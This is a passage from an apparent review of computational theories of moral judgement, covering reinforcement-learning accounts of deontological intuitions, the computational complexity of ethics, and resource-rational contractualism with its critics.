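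These results have not held up well overall. Paul Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis, *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments about sacrificial dilemmas*, pooled experiments with about 14,000 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, even for personal dilemmas alone. Bialek and Terbeck cite an argument by Jonathan Baron and colleagues that high scorers on the reflection test differ because they tend to be open-minded thinkers, not because they reflect more during the experiment. Terbeck also found that a drug that dampened emotional responses made people less willing to sacrifice one person, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. People who gave deontological verdicts were still sensitive to consequences under cognitive load. Comparing five deaths with one may be easy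 enough to do intuitively, in which case a second task would not prevent it.

Evidence from brain damage is more favourable. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, cites three studies in which patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to bring feelings into decisions, gave fewer deontological verdicts on personal dilemmas. Cushman agrees with Greene that two processes compete but thinks "emotion" and "reasoning" are the wrong names for them, because both processes need information and feeling. Calculating that five is more than one gives someone no motive to act unless they also care about the deaths, and a person who recoils from the push must first work out what the bystander is doing. Cushman proposes instead that one process attaches value to actions, such as hitting, and the other to outcomes, such as a broken nose.

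### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Cushman drew on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. Crockett (2013) proposed a similar theory the same year in *Models of morality*. Both theories rely on the distinction between model-based and model-free learning. A model-based learner builds a model of what leads to what, predicts the outcome of each available action, and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. This is flexible, but it takes a lot of computing when there are many possibilities. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each kind of situation and chooses the action with the highest value, which is quick but doesn't predict what will happen.

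The basic rule for learning a stored value is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where Q is the stored value of the act, r is the reward or punishment that followed it this time, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error. Suppose that a boy has no feelings either way about pushing people, so Q starts at 0. He pushes another child, and the child's tears and a scolding together amount to a punishment of −10. With a learning rate of 0.2, three such episodes change the value as follows:

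- 0 + 0.2(−10 − 0) = −2
- −2 + 0.2(−10 + 2) = −3.6
- −3.6 + 0.2(−10 + 3.6) = −4.88

The steps get smaller because each punishment is less of a surprise than the last. The boy doesn't have to remember any of the episodes, only the current value, which the next punishment will update. Even if the scolding comes later, he can still learn to attach a negative value to pushing. Once he has learned to dislike the sight of his father striding across the playground, that dislike can serve as the punishment for whatever he did just before.

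Crockett suggests that people add the stored value of an act to the value of its predicted outcomes, and that the total determines how likely they are to favour it. If each life counts as 1 and doing nothing has a value of 0, the switch and the push both have a predicted value of +4. Flipping a switch has no history of punishment, so its total is 4. Pushing has a stored value of −4.88, so its total is −0.88. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−V)), turns a total V into a probability of acting, which here is 98% for the switch and 29% for the push. After only two punishments, the total for the push would have been 0.4 and the probability 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many punishments would offset the value of a life.

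A stored value can persist when the outcome no longer matters. Cushman describes experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, is fed until it loses interest in food, and is then returned to the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, as it would if the stored value of pressing contained no information about food. The same reasoning applies to a story which stipulates that a push will hurt nobody. The stipulation changes the predicted outcome, but it gives the boy no experience of harmless pushing, so his stored value is still −4.88. If he did push someone harmlessly, with r = 0, the value would rise only to −3.9. Crockett allows for a faster change, in which people retrain their stored values by imagining outcomes.

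None of these steps contains a moral principle, such as that harming people is wrong or that a means differs from a side effect. They are still an algorithm in the sense this subject requires, because they take in a representation of an act and its situation, retrieve and combine the values through definite operations, and produce a verdict. The theory describes the steps in more detail than Mikhail's does, and it has some support at Marr's implementation level. In experiments with monkeys, dopamine neurons at first fired when the animals received juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead and no longer responded to the juice, as expected if they signal prediction error.

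### Aversion to acts that do no harm

The clearest sign of stored values in the moral domain comes from a 2012 experiment in which Cushman and colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms. Participants hit an experimenter's "leg", which was a plastic pipe under his trousers, with a hammer, smacked a realistic baby doll against a table, and fired a heavy replica gun at an experimenter's face. The researchers measured how much the participants' peripheral blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. The vessels narrowed more when people performed these acts than when they watched someone else do them or made similar movements with no pretend victim. Watching produced no more narrowing than the harmless movements did. If participants had been reacting only to the thought of a real injury, watching should have disturbed them too. However, performing an act may also bring its usual result to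 mind more vividly than watching it does.

Later studies by Cushman and others link this aversion to moral verdicts. People rated how upset they would be by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by outcomes such as seeing a footballer break his leg. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted deontological verdicts on dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart, while aversion to the outcomes predicted them weakly or not at all. But Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, points out that these are only correlations. People who take the rule "do not harm" seriously might both condemn the push and dislike miming a stabbing.

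Ayars also argues that finding an act aversive is different from finding it wrong. Her example is Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens everyone there. Sam may never enjoy a café again, but he doesn't think other people are wrong to go. Similarly, the participants who hated smacking the doll presumably did not think it immoral. Ayars suggests that people may also have to recognise that an act breaks a rule, and that the stored aversion gives the rule its force. This compromise is plausible, but it loses much of the theory's simplicity by bringing back rules. Cushman himself accepts that people learn many prohibitions, such as religious bans on pork, as explicit rules, and that the aversion to incest between siblings is partly innate.

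If verdicts depend on stored values, people with different histories should reach different verdicts. Ayars finds little evidence that they do. Boys fight more than girls and see more violence on screen, yet in an online study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to approve of cases like the footbridge. Children as young as three condemn the push. The comparison between men and women is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory depends on what followed the violence as well as how much of it there was. A boy who wins his fights might learn to like them. Stored values also level off as punishments accumulate. At the learning rate used above, ten punishments bring the value to −8.9 and twenty bring it only to −9.9, so people with very different experiences could have nearly the same aversion.

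Cushman made the riskier prediction that people would judge a typical way of harming someone more harshly than an unusual way that used the same force. Ayars replies that people condemned pushing the man with a long pole just as much as pushing him by hand. Cushman could answer that the bad value attaches to "pushing a person" by any means, since the theory allows values for abstract descriptions. But unless researchers specify beforehand which descriptions carry values, they can make the theory fit almost any verdict.

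### Experiments that control what people learn

Experimenters can avoid guessing about people's pasts by supplying the rewards and punishments themselves. Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, had 130 people face the same dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives was approaching a junction. Participants could send it left, towards a city reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people and kill about 2% of them. They could instead send it right, onto a closed track where it might kill one colleague. Going left obeyed the track closure and the rule against killing, while going right meant fewer expected deaths. Either choice could end with nobody hurt.

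The computer that controlled the junction made an error 30% of the time and sent the wagon the other way. Suppose a participant chooses left, the wagon goes right by mistake, and everyone survives. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again, because that choice preceded a good result. A model-based learner becomes less likely to choose left, because the right-hand track turned out to be safe.

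When the computer had obeyed, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. Purely model-free learners would have shown the same gap in both conditions, and purely model-based learners would have reversed it after errors. A mixture of the two would leave almost no gap after errors, as observed. In a mathematical model fitted to each person's choices, model-based learning had an average weight of 45%. The weights varied a lot between people, but the effects on choice were only a few percentage points, and most participants usually repeated their previous choice.

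Tahmasebi and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people learned how much to rely on each of two strategies, following rules or weighing costs and benefits. They acknowledge that participants may simply have learned which key to press. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) provides better evidence that people learn about strategies. Participants came to rely more on whichever approach had led to better results, and the change carried over to a general questionnaire about utilitarian attitudes.

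People may rely more on model-free learning when they are learning to avoid harming others. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, gave 36 people 272 trials each of a similar task, in which they chose between pictures to avoid electric shocks to themselves on some trials and to a stranger on others. The weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. Participants were especially likely to abandon a choice after it led to pain for the stranger, even if the pain resulted from an unlikely event. They responded just as quickly for the stranger as for themselves, so they were probably not just paying less attention when the shocks were for the stranger.

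A larger study, *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (Huang, Du and Zhen, 2026), found a different pattern when 92 adults earned money for themselves and for an anonymous future participant. Participants relied less on both model-based and model-free learning when deciding for the other person, and the drop in model-based learning was smaller among those who cared more about others' interests. The two studies don't strictly conflict, since one concerned pain and the other money, and planning improved people's results only in the newer study. But the claim that people learn not to harm others mainly by habit rests on a small experiment with abstract pictures. Lockwood and colleagues found that people's reliance on model-free learning for the stranger varied with their moral judgements, but this correlation across individuals does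 not show that the habits produced the judgements.

People still rely on model-free learning even when they could calculate. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory that people approximate agreement using limited mental resources, takes this as a sign that computing capacity alone does not determine which process people use to make moral judgements.

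### Fine distinctions and trade-offs

Even when nobody pushes anyone, people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect, and a stored dislike of pushing cannot explain this. Crockett discusses a version of the footbridge case in which the bystander flips a switch that drops the man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. People judge this more harshly than diverting the trolley towards a man on a side track.

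Cushman's explanation is that people store values for mental acts, such as adopting a goal, as well as for physical ones. To use the trapdoor, the bystander must adopt the goal of having the trolley hit the man, whereas diverting a trolley requires no such goal. Adopting the goal of harming someone has usually gone badly in the past, so it has a negative value.

Crockett instead explains the difference by proposing that, as people search through possible outcomes, a reflex makes them stop following a line of thought when it reaches something terrible. In the side-track case, the rescue and the death are on separate branches. If people cut off the branch with the death, the rescue still counts, and flipping the switch is worth 5 instead of 4. In the trapdoor case, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch. Someone who stops at the death never reaches the rescue, so flipping the switch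 is worth nothing. This explanation requires people to think about the events in causal order, but not to have been punished for pursuing harmful goals.

Either way, people must represent what causes what and what the bystander is aiming at, much as in Mikhail's act trees. Crockett explicitly adopts Mikhail's idea of a structural description. The learned-values view is therefore mainly a rival to the last part of his model, where the mind applies rules. Values can shift a verdict slightly without settling it, which fits the small and unreliable differences between the loop and man-in-front cases better than a strict prohibition does.

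The distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions also has more than one explanation. Cushman suggests that model-free learning attaches values to particular acts but not to doing nothing, which is always an option. People would then need controlled thought to condemn an omission fully. As evidence, Cushman and Greene report in *The Philosopher in the Theater* that a brain region associated with controlled thought was more active when people judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful acts, and was most active in those who condemned the omissions most. But they also report that people see acts as more causal than omissions even in non-moral cases, such as rolling a ball at bowling pins versus merely letting it roll. So part of the moral difference may come from how people understand causes, regardless of the values they have learned.

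Trade-offs are a harder test. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022) used a dilemma about a war in which bombing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. Participants could choose no bombing, full bombing or something in between, and the researchers varied how many lives each sacrifice would save. People often chose a compromise, and their choices responded to how many people would die. The choices also largely met the standards of consistency that economists apply to rational choice. Guzmán and colleagues propose that the mind unconsciously ranks all the options by how right they are and picks the best one.

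Greene's theory does not predict this, because if either the emotion or the calculation wins, the answer should be one extreme or the other. Adding a stored value to a predicted one doesn't explain it much better. If every civilian death counts equally and saves the same number of soldiers, then whatever makes the first death worth accepting makes the last one worth accepting too. Random variation could produce some intermediate answers, but not consistent ones. A model-based learner could reach a stable compromise if each further civilian death counted for more than the one before. That would preserve the general framework, but the model-based system would have to produce most of the moral judgement and take into account much more than the number of survivors.

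Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) argue that children can't learn from experience how to balance the interests of every set of people in every situation, so they must acquire abstract principles with different weights. In response to this problem, *A computational theory of learning moral weights* (Spiteri, Maier and Lieder, 2026) proposes that people learn the weights by reinforcement. In the model, a person gives more weight to a group's welfare if considering it led to better results than expected, and less if it led to worse ones. The researchers simulated markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, and other settings that reward exploiting them. The simulations reproduced known patterns in how much people from different small-scale societies give in a sharing game and how often people in 188 Italian municipalities return lost letters. This shows that reinforcement could produce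 such differences, but not that it did. The simulated people also begin with the ability to think about other people's welfare, so the model doesn't explain where that ability comes from.

### What people could know about a stored value

A stored value does not record the experiences that produced it. The boy's −4.88 could have come from three punishments of −10 or a single punishment of −24.4, and he cannot work out which from the number alone. As an adult, he might know that he finds the push wrong and how strongly he feels about it, but not what made him feel that way. A verdict based on predicted outcomes should be easier to explain, because the person has just compared those outcomes. The theory therefore predicts that people will explain their approval of the switch better than their condemnation of the push. This prediction is not certain, since people may also compare outcomes without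 noticing.

Cushman also predicts that people asked to justify a verdict will reason about outcomes, because that is how controlled reasoning works. If the verdict came from a stored dislike of the act, they will look for a harmful outcome to explain it, perhaps even one that the story has ruled out. The result would be confabulation, a sincere explanation that does not describe what caused the verdict.

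There is some direct evidence that people can miss what they have learned. Maier and colleagues report that their participants changed how much weight they gave to moral rules without being aware of it. But people who don't notice such a change may still be able to report its result, for example that they now care less about rules. They might even guess the cause correctly. If they did so by thinking about which of their choices had turned out well, they would be inferring the cause from their own behaviour rather than introspecting.

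## The view that moral judgement approximates agreement at limited cost

A person can retrieve a stored value almost instantly, but working out the results of every available act may take more time than anyone has. Some researchers therefore start from the limits on what a mind can compute. They ask what moral judgement would ideally achieve, and then which shortcuts would come close to it with reasonable effort. Psychologists call a procedure resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time, information and computing power. The most developed moral theory of this kind is resource-rational contractualism, which takes the ideal to be whatever the people affected by an act would agree to.

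### How quickly the options multiply

Suppose that a river is about to flood a town and an official has a list of 30 possible measures, such as closing a bridge or opening a school as a shelter. She can adopt or reject each one. If the value of each measure did not depend on the others, she could go down the list once and adopt the good ones. But closing the bridge may be a bad idea if the shelter is on the far side of it. To be certain of finding the best plan, she may have to compare every combination, and there are

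2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

of them, including the one in which she does nothing. At one per second, this would take her 34 years.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes the same calculation for a salad bar with 30 ingredients, some of which taste good separately but terrible together. A faster mind wouldn't help for long, because each extra option doubles the number of combinations. At a billion combinations per second, 30 options take about a second, 50 take 13 days and 60 take 37 years. If the order of the measures matters, the numbers grow even faster. Ten measures allow 1,023 plans with at least one measure, but 9,864,100 if the official also has to choose their order.

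Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. They usually call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size n, such as n². The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that meet this standard. The class NP contains those for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard. For example, the official may want a team of a certain size in which no two volunteers refuse to work together. She can quickly check a suggested team, but no known method quickly finds one from every possible list of volunteers.

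A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time procedure can solve such problems, although nobody has proved it. PSPACE contains NP and is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer every case, even with unlimited time.

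These categories are a rough guide to what is practical. A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable but would be too slow to use, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps is practical for someone choosing among four options.

### Which moral problems are tractable

Stenseke applies this theory to the problems an agent must solve to follow a moral theory. The analysis starts at Marr's computational level, with what the agent has to work out, and collects known results on how much computation an exact answer requires. Some of these results follow.

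| What the agent has to do | Cost of an exact answer |
|---|---|
| Choose the best single act, knowing what each would lead to | Grows in proportion to the number of acts |
| Choose the best combination of acts | Doubles with each extra act |
| Find the most probable explanation of events in a network of causes | NP-complete |
| Plan a limited number of steps with only part of the situation in view | PSPACE-complete |
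| Plan in the same conditions with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable |
| Find the stable outcome of a two-person game that is best for the worse-off player | NP-complete |

Only the first of these is tractable, and it assumes that the agent already knows what every act would lead to.

Rules look like an escape. If the official has a rule to evacuate the hospital first, she only needs to recognise that it applies. But Stenseke points out that somebody has to find a good rule, so the cost of reasoning or learning comes earlier instead of disappearing. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs in order to choose from a finite set of candidate rules:

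n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidates, ε is the error rate the learner will tolerate, and δ is the risk of exceeding that rate. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that the examples are typical of the cases to come. With 2³⁰ candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, about 508 examples are enough. But finding a candidate that fits all 508 may still require an enormous search, which is NP-hard for some kinds of rule.

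Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis" that human moral thinking must also be computationally tractable. If that is right, people cannot be computing the exact best answer to every situation. This rules out a purely model-based judge who predicts and compares everything, but it doesn't rule out Mikhail's or Cushman's theories, because the act tree for the footbridge case has only a few branches and retrieving a stored value takes very little computation.

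The argument is limited because its results describe worst cases, and everyday moral problems may be small or have a structure that makes them easy. Stenseke also warns that applying the results to people depends on speculative assumptions about whether the mind is a computer and, if so, what kind.

For several of these problems, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best is NP-hard, so settling for near-best answers doesn't remove the difficulty. Someone who thinks the mind approximates some ideal therefore can't assume that it always comes close, and has to explain what the ideal is, which shortcuts people take, and where those shortcuts go wrong.

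### Agreement as the ideal

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) starts from the function of morality. People have different interests, and how well each person does depends on what others choose, so they need a way to settle conflicts and cooperate. Contractualism is the philosophical view that the right arrangements are those the relevant people would agree to. The paper bases a psychological theory on this view. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate over that particular case. This is rarely possible, so people use methods that take less time and effort but tend to produce similar results. Tenenbaum, Goodman and colleagues (2025) have proposed building AI systems that do the same.

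To say what people would agree to, Levine and colleagues use a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are what the deal is worth to each of them, and d₁ and d₂ are what each would have without a deal.

In their example, two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben, divide ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to Ann and $2 to Ben. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

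| Ann's tokens | Ben's tokens | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | $3 | $14 | $17 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | $10 | $0 | $10 | 0 |

Giving every token to Ben (top row) produces the largest sum, so a utilitarian who cares only about total benefit should prefer it, but Ann has no reason to accept. The equal split (middle row) produces the largest product, and Levine and colleagues think ordinary people would find it fairer. It would still have the largest product if a token were worth $200 to Ben, because multiplying one person's gains by a constant scales every division's product equally.

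Bargaining power does change the result. Suppose that Ben will receive $8 from someone else if the talks fail. If Ann gets x tokens, the product is now x(2(10 − x) − 8), which is largest when x is 3. Ben gets seven tokens because he can more easily walk away. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people divided resources in ways close to the Nash solution and considered the results fair.

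But people don't always think a deal is fair just because both sides would accept it. A worker with no alternatives might agree to terrible conditions for very low pay and still be better off than with no job. The Nash solution predicts this kind of deal, which many people think is wrong. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

It came up again in June 2026, when *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked participants about two scenarios with outcomes of the kind Nash's theory recommends. Over 80% judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. A rational bargain can therefore strike people as clearly wrong, though two scenarios are too few to show how often this happens.

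Levine and colleagues suggest that in such cases people may be negotiating over a rule for a whole society rather than over one job. Someone who could end up on either side of the rule has a reason to want it to protect the weaker party. John Rawls used a similar idea when he imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society.

This reply makes the ideal less definite. A deal between two people who know their own strength and a deal behind a veil of ignorance can lead to opposite verdicts on the worker's contract. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates two philosophical traditions: the contractarian, in which self-interested people strike the best bargain they can, and the contractualist, in which people look for terms they can justify to each other. Levine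 and colleagues deliberately use "contractualist" for both. The shared label is harmless, but a theory that predicts verdicts has to specify which kind of agreement people are trying to approximate, and Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that it needs independent standards of fairness to do so.

### Two ways to save effort

People can save effort in how they reach an agreement and in what it covers. They can negotiate, imagine how the negotiation would go, or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can settle a single case, or save effort by agreeing more generally on how much each person's welfare should count or which kinds of act to allow. Combining the three ways of reaching an agreement with the three things it can cover gives nine methods.

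| What the agreement covers | Negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Two friends discuss how to split a taxi fare | Virtual bargaining: would she agree if I could ask her? | Precedent: nobody objected last time |
| How much each person's welfare counts | An employee complains that her boss undervalues her | Would he feel that I care about him enough? | Weigh costs and benefits with the usual weights |
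| Kinds of act | Fishermen agree on limits for their fishery | Universalisation: what if everybody did that? | Follow the rule |

Levine and colleagues call the middle column model-based and the last column model-free, but they use these words slightly differently from Cushman's earlier theory, because the model they mean is a model of the negotiation. Parents who divide a cake by an old family understanding that all their children count equally are model-free in this new sense, because they don't imagine the children negotiating. They are still model-based in Cushman's sense, because they have to predict how happy each slice will make each child.

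A rule saves effort only if it covers the right number of cases. Levine and colleagues compare a rule against stealing from a particular woman in a floral dress in a particular café on 7 May with the rule "Don't do anything!" The first rule will almost never apply again, and the second is wrong whenever someone ought to act. A useful rule makes some mistakes, but too few to justify thinking through every case from scratch.

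The theory also predicts that people will switch from a method that takes little effort to one that takes more when a situation is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they expect to gain personally from reopening the question. In the first months of the COVID pandemic, people adopted sweeping rules such as isolating completely. They later worked out exceptions, such as meeting a small fixed group of friends or taking off a mask outdoors.

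Knowing the purpose of a rule helps people find the exceptions. In a coffee shop, a customer who received the wrong drink may go straight to the front of the queue, but one who is in a hurry may not. Both would benefit from skipping the queue, so the benefit can't explain the difference. Levine and colleagues suggest that people infer what the queue is for, which is to share out the waiting as well as the coffee, and so make an exception for the customer with the wrong drink, who has already waited.

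Greene's and Cushman's theories describe two processes, weighing costs and benefits and condemning certain acts. On this account, both are lower-effort substitutes for negotiation, so they are not inherently opposed. Earlier psychologists had suggested that moral rules are shortcuts for maximising total welfare. Levine and colleagues argue that mutual benefit explains familiar rules better. Taking a coat from a rich man and giving it to a poor one may increase total welfare, but property rules forbid it. People also think that a promise binds even when breaking it would help someone else slightly more than it would hurt the person it was made to. A utilitarian can reply that secure property and reliable promises increase welfare in the long run, so these examples support the contractualist reading without proving it.

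The theory does not easily explain why people judge the footbridge and switch cases differently. Presumably neither the man on the footbridge nor the worker on the side track would agree to be killed. If all six people had to decide without knowing who would be where, each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the bystander acted and a one in six chance if he didn't, so they would have the same reason to accept the push as the switch. A defender of the theory could say that people don't imagine agreement about each case, but reuse a rule against grabbing others without their consent, which benefits everyone in ordinary life. The theory would then need Mikhail's act trees, Cushman's stored values or something similar to explain how the rule distinguishes the two cases. It explains why a mind would have such rules better than it explains what they are.

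### Virtual bargaining and universalisation

Virtual bargaining means settling a particular case by imagining a negotiation over it. Someone hungry at work might wonder whether to take a granola bar from a colleague's desk. She works out what each of them would gain or lose, imagines asking, and takes the bar only if she thinks the colleague would say yes. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient after a car crash relies on similar reasoning, because the law presumes the patient would consent.

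*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people use this method to decide when they may break a rule. Participants read about someone who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of contact. Three procedures can give different answers in a case like this, for example if the painter would receive $10,000 and restoring the house would cost $2,000. A strict rule against interfering with other people's property forbids the painting however the money is divided. A comparison of total costs and benefits permits it even if the painter keeps all the money. Virtual bargaining permits it only if the neighbour gets enough of the money that he would have agreed.

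Participants' verdicts followed the third pattern. People thought the painting was permissible if the neighbour received a large enough share, so a model based on virtual bargaining described their verdicts better than models based on rules or total welfare. This is good evidence that imagined consent affects verdicts, at least in a case designed to reveal that effect.

Other researchers have found similar effects when real money was at stake. They ran five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 participants, using a new game that separates concern for agreement from concern for consequences and from rule-following. Agreement, consent and mutual interest strongly influenced people's choices in the game, and also influenced moral judgements in three settings.

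Virtual bargaining differs from the usual approach in game theory, which looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. A Nash equilibrium is different from Nash's bargaining solution. Two people who have made a deal may each do better by breaking it, so a good deal need not be an equilibrium. Levine and colleagues report that people in experimental games often choose the mutually beneficial deal anyway, even though they can't discuss it.

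None of this shows that people simulate a negotiation. Someone could reach the same verdicts on the blue house with a learned rule against profiting from other people's property without compensating them well. The two procedures would be weakly equivalent in Buller's sense, at least for this case. One way to tell them apart is to vary what the other person believes, because someone who imagines a negotiation should care what the other side thinks is happening, even if the other side is mistaken. Experiments on dividing resources provide some evidence of this: participants pay attention to how their partner perceives the division, even when that perception is false. This makes a simple stored rule less likely, but it shows only that people model each other's reactions, not that they simulate a full negotiation.

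If people make moral judgements by simulating negotiations, children's moral judgements should change as they learn to reason about agreements. Preschool children already think it permissible to cause someone a small harm to spare the same person a larger one, as the person would presumably want. Children who work together and receive unequal rewards often share the surplus. Levine and colleagues call these findings circumstantial evidence for this view, since nobody has yet shown that the judgements appear when children become able to reason about agreement.

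Universalisation applies the same idea to rules. Before acting, a person asks what would happen if everybody who wanted to do the same thing did it. Suppose a lake can support three people using a new kind of net, but a fourth would start to wipe out the fish. A woman in the village who wants to use the net can go ahead if nobody else is interested. If twenty others also want to, the villagers would not agree to let everyone do so, and she should not make an exception for herself. Her own net would do the same negligible harm in both situations, so someone who considered only the predicted consequences of her act would permit it in both. A stored rule would not help either, because the net is new.

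Levine and colleagues cite several studies in which many people spontaneously used universalisation to judge whether one person may perform one act. The theory also predicts that people use universalisation to decide which rules a group should adopt, but researchers have not yet tested this. This prediction matters because the theory relies on universalisation to explain how a community could arrive at rules that protect people with little bargaining power.

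### Whether people really imagine negotiating

Levine and colleagues replied to the commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They say their critics made the limits of the theory clearer, and they use the objections to revise and extend it. Many of the objections concern the step from an ideal of agreement to a claim about what happens in the mind.

In their commentary *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, Mullen and Bauman (2026) accept that moral thinking is contractualist but deny that it works by simulating a bargaining process. They explain that such a simulation would often go wrong because negotiators overestimate how strong their arguments are, how fair their position is and how far others will agree with them. Negotiators may misunderstand the other side even after a real negotiation. The hungry colleague in the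 office may therefore be too confident that she is welcome to the granola bar.

People may still simulate negotiations despite this bias, and the bias could help test whether they do, because an egocentric simulation should produce errors in the judge's own favour. If the painter were more likely than an onlooker to think the neighbour would accept a small share, that would be some evidence that the painter was running a biased simulation. If both gave the same answer, they might instead be applying a rule about fair compensation. The test would have to rule out greed, perhaps by paying both people for correctly guessing what the neighbour would accept.

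Mullen and Bauman also object that the theory neglects how people reach an outcome. If people think a procedure was fair, for instance because it was unbiased and gave them a say, they often accept a result they would otherwise reject. A mind that considered only how much each person gained would overlook the fairness of the procedure.

Another commentator suggests that people sometimes first decide that a situation is governed by a rule and then try to find out what the rule is, without considering anyone's preferences. For example, a driver at an unfamiliar junction looks for a sign rather than wondering what the other drivers would accept. People should be more likely to do this in public, among strangers, and when failing to coordinate would be costly. Within a family, where people know each other's preferences, bargaining over the particular case makes more sense. Experimenters could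 vary these conditions and see whether people switch between the two methods.

A more basic objection is that moral norms don't feel like bargains. People experience them as imposed from outside and not theirs to change. Levine and colleagues could answer that most people inherit their rules and take no part in negotiating them. A girl who learns not to slurp soup in front of her grandmother has no say in the rule, whatever compromise led to it. The feeling that a norm is fixed is therefore weak evidence about where it came from. By the same reasoning, introspection by people following inherited rules can't provide reliable support for the theory.

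### Whether another ideal would fit as well

Other critics accept the general method but question whether agreement should be the ideal. One commentary argues that other moral theories can be combined with resource-rationality in the same way. Its main example is global consequentialism, which judges rules, motives and habits, as well as acts, by their consequences. A mind that aimed at the best consequences but had little time would also use rules, weigh some people's welfare more heavily than others' and make exceptions in unusual cases.

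This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the available data can show which of several possible procedures produced them. A theory that combines an ideal with a list of shortcuts can explain almost any verdict. A verdict that matches what people would agree to counts as support for the ideal, and any other verdict can be attributed to a shortcut. Dismissing awkward verdicts as performance errors creates a similar problem for Mikhail's theory.

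Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases where the ideals lead to different verdicts, as with the ten tokens, and by saying in advance which shortcut people will use. They could also give people more time and information. Verdicts should then move towards equal splits and shared gains if people are approximating agreement, or towards giving Ben everything if they are approximating the best total outcome.

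Moral judgements about those who can't negotiate are especially hard to explain as approximations of agreement. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues underestimate how many ordinary moral judgements their theory can't easily explain, and overestimate how many are difficult for rival theories. Neither a cow nor a person who will be born in 2200 can bargain with us, yet many people think it wrong to harm them. A utilitarian ideal easily includes both, since they can suffer.

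Levine and colleagues already exclude some judgements from the theory, such as the condemnation of acts without victims. They also think that natural selection explains parents' sense of duty to their children better than agreement does. They offer two explanations for concern about distant strangers. People may extend a rule beyond the cases it was made for, as when a shopkeeper treats a passing tourist like a regular customer. They may also be generous to those who can't repay them in order to look like good partners to those who can. Both explanations could be extended to animals, but it is hard to see what verdict about animals they would rule out.

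### Whether cost decides which method people use

A resource-rational theory should predict which method a person will use from how much effort each method takes and how accurate it is, so high stakes should lead people to think harder. But some commentators point out that people often follow rules rather than calculate in life-and-death dilemmas. They suggest this is because people understand how their judgements look to others, and a person who refuses to sacrifice anyone seems warm and trustworthy. On that view, someone might stick to a rule because the stakes are high and others are watching.

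*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* supports the same conclusion, objecting that computing capacity alone does not determine which process people use. Levine and colleagues could add reputation to the factors people weigh, and they already allow that people reopen an agreement when they expect to gain by doing so. But each added factor makes the prediction harder to test, unless they can measure that factor separately.

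### What an agreement might look like in the mind

According to the theory, people retrieve, compare and revise agreements, but it does not specify what form an agreement takes in the mind. Two commentators argue that it needs an explicit data structure, meaning a definite way of storing a contract so that mental operations can use it. The theory depends on comparing how much mental effort these operations take, which nobody can work out without knowing the data structure. Specifying one would also let researchers make predictions. For example, they could predict at what point people will replace a list of special cases with a general rule.

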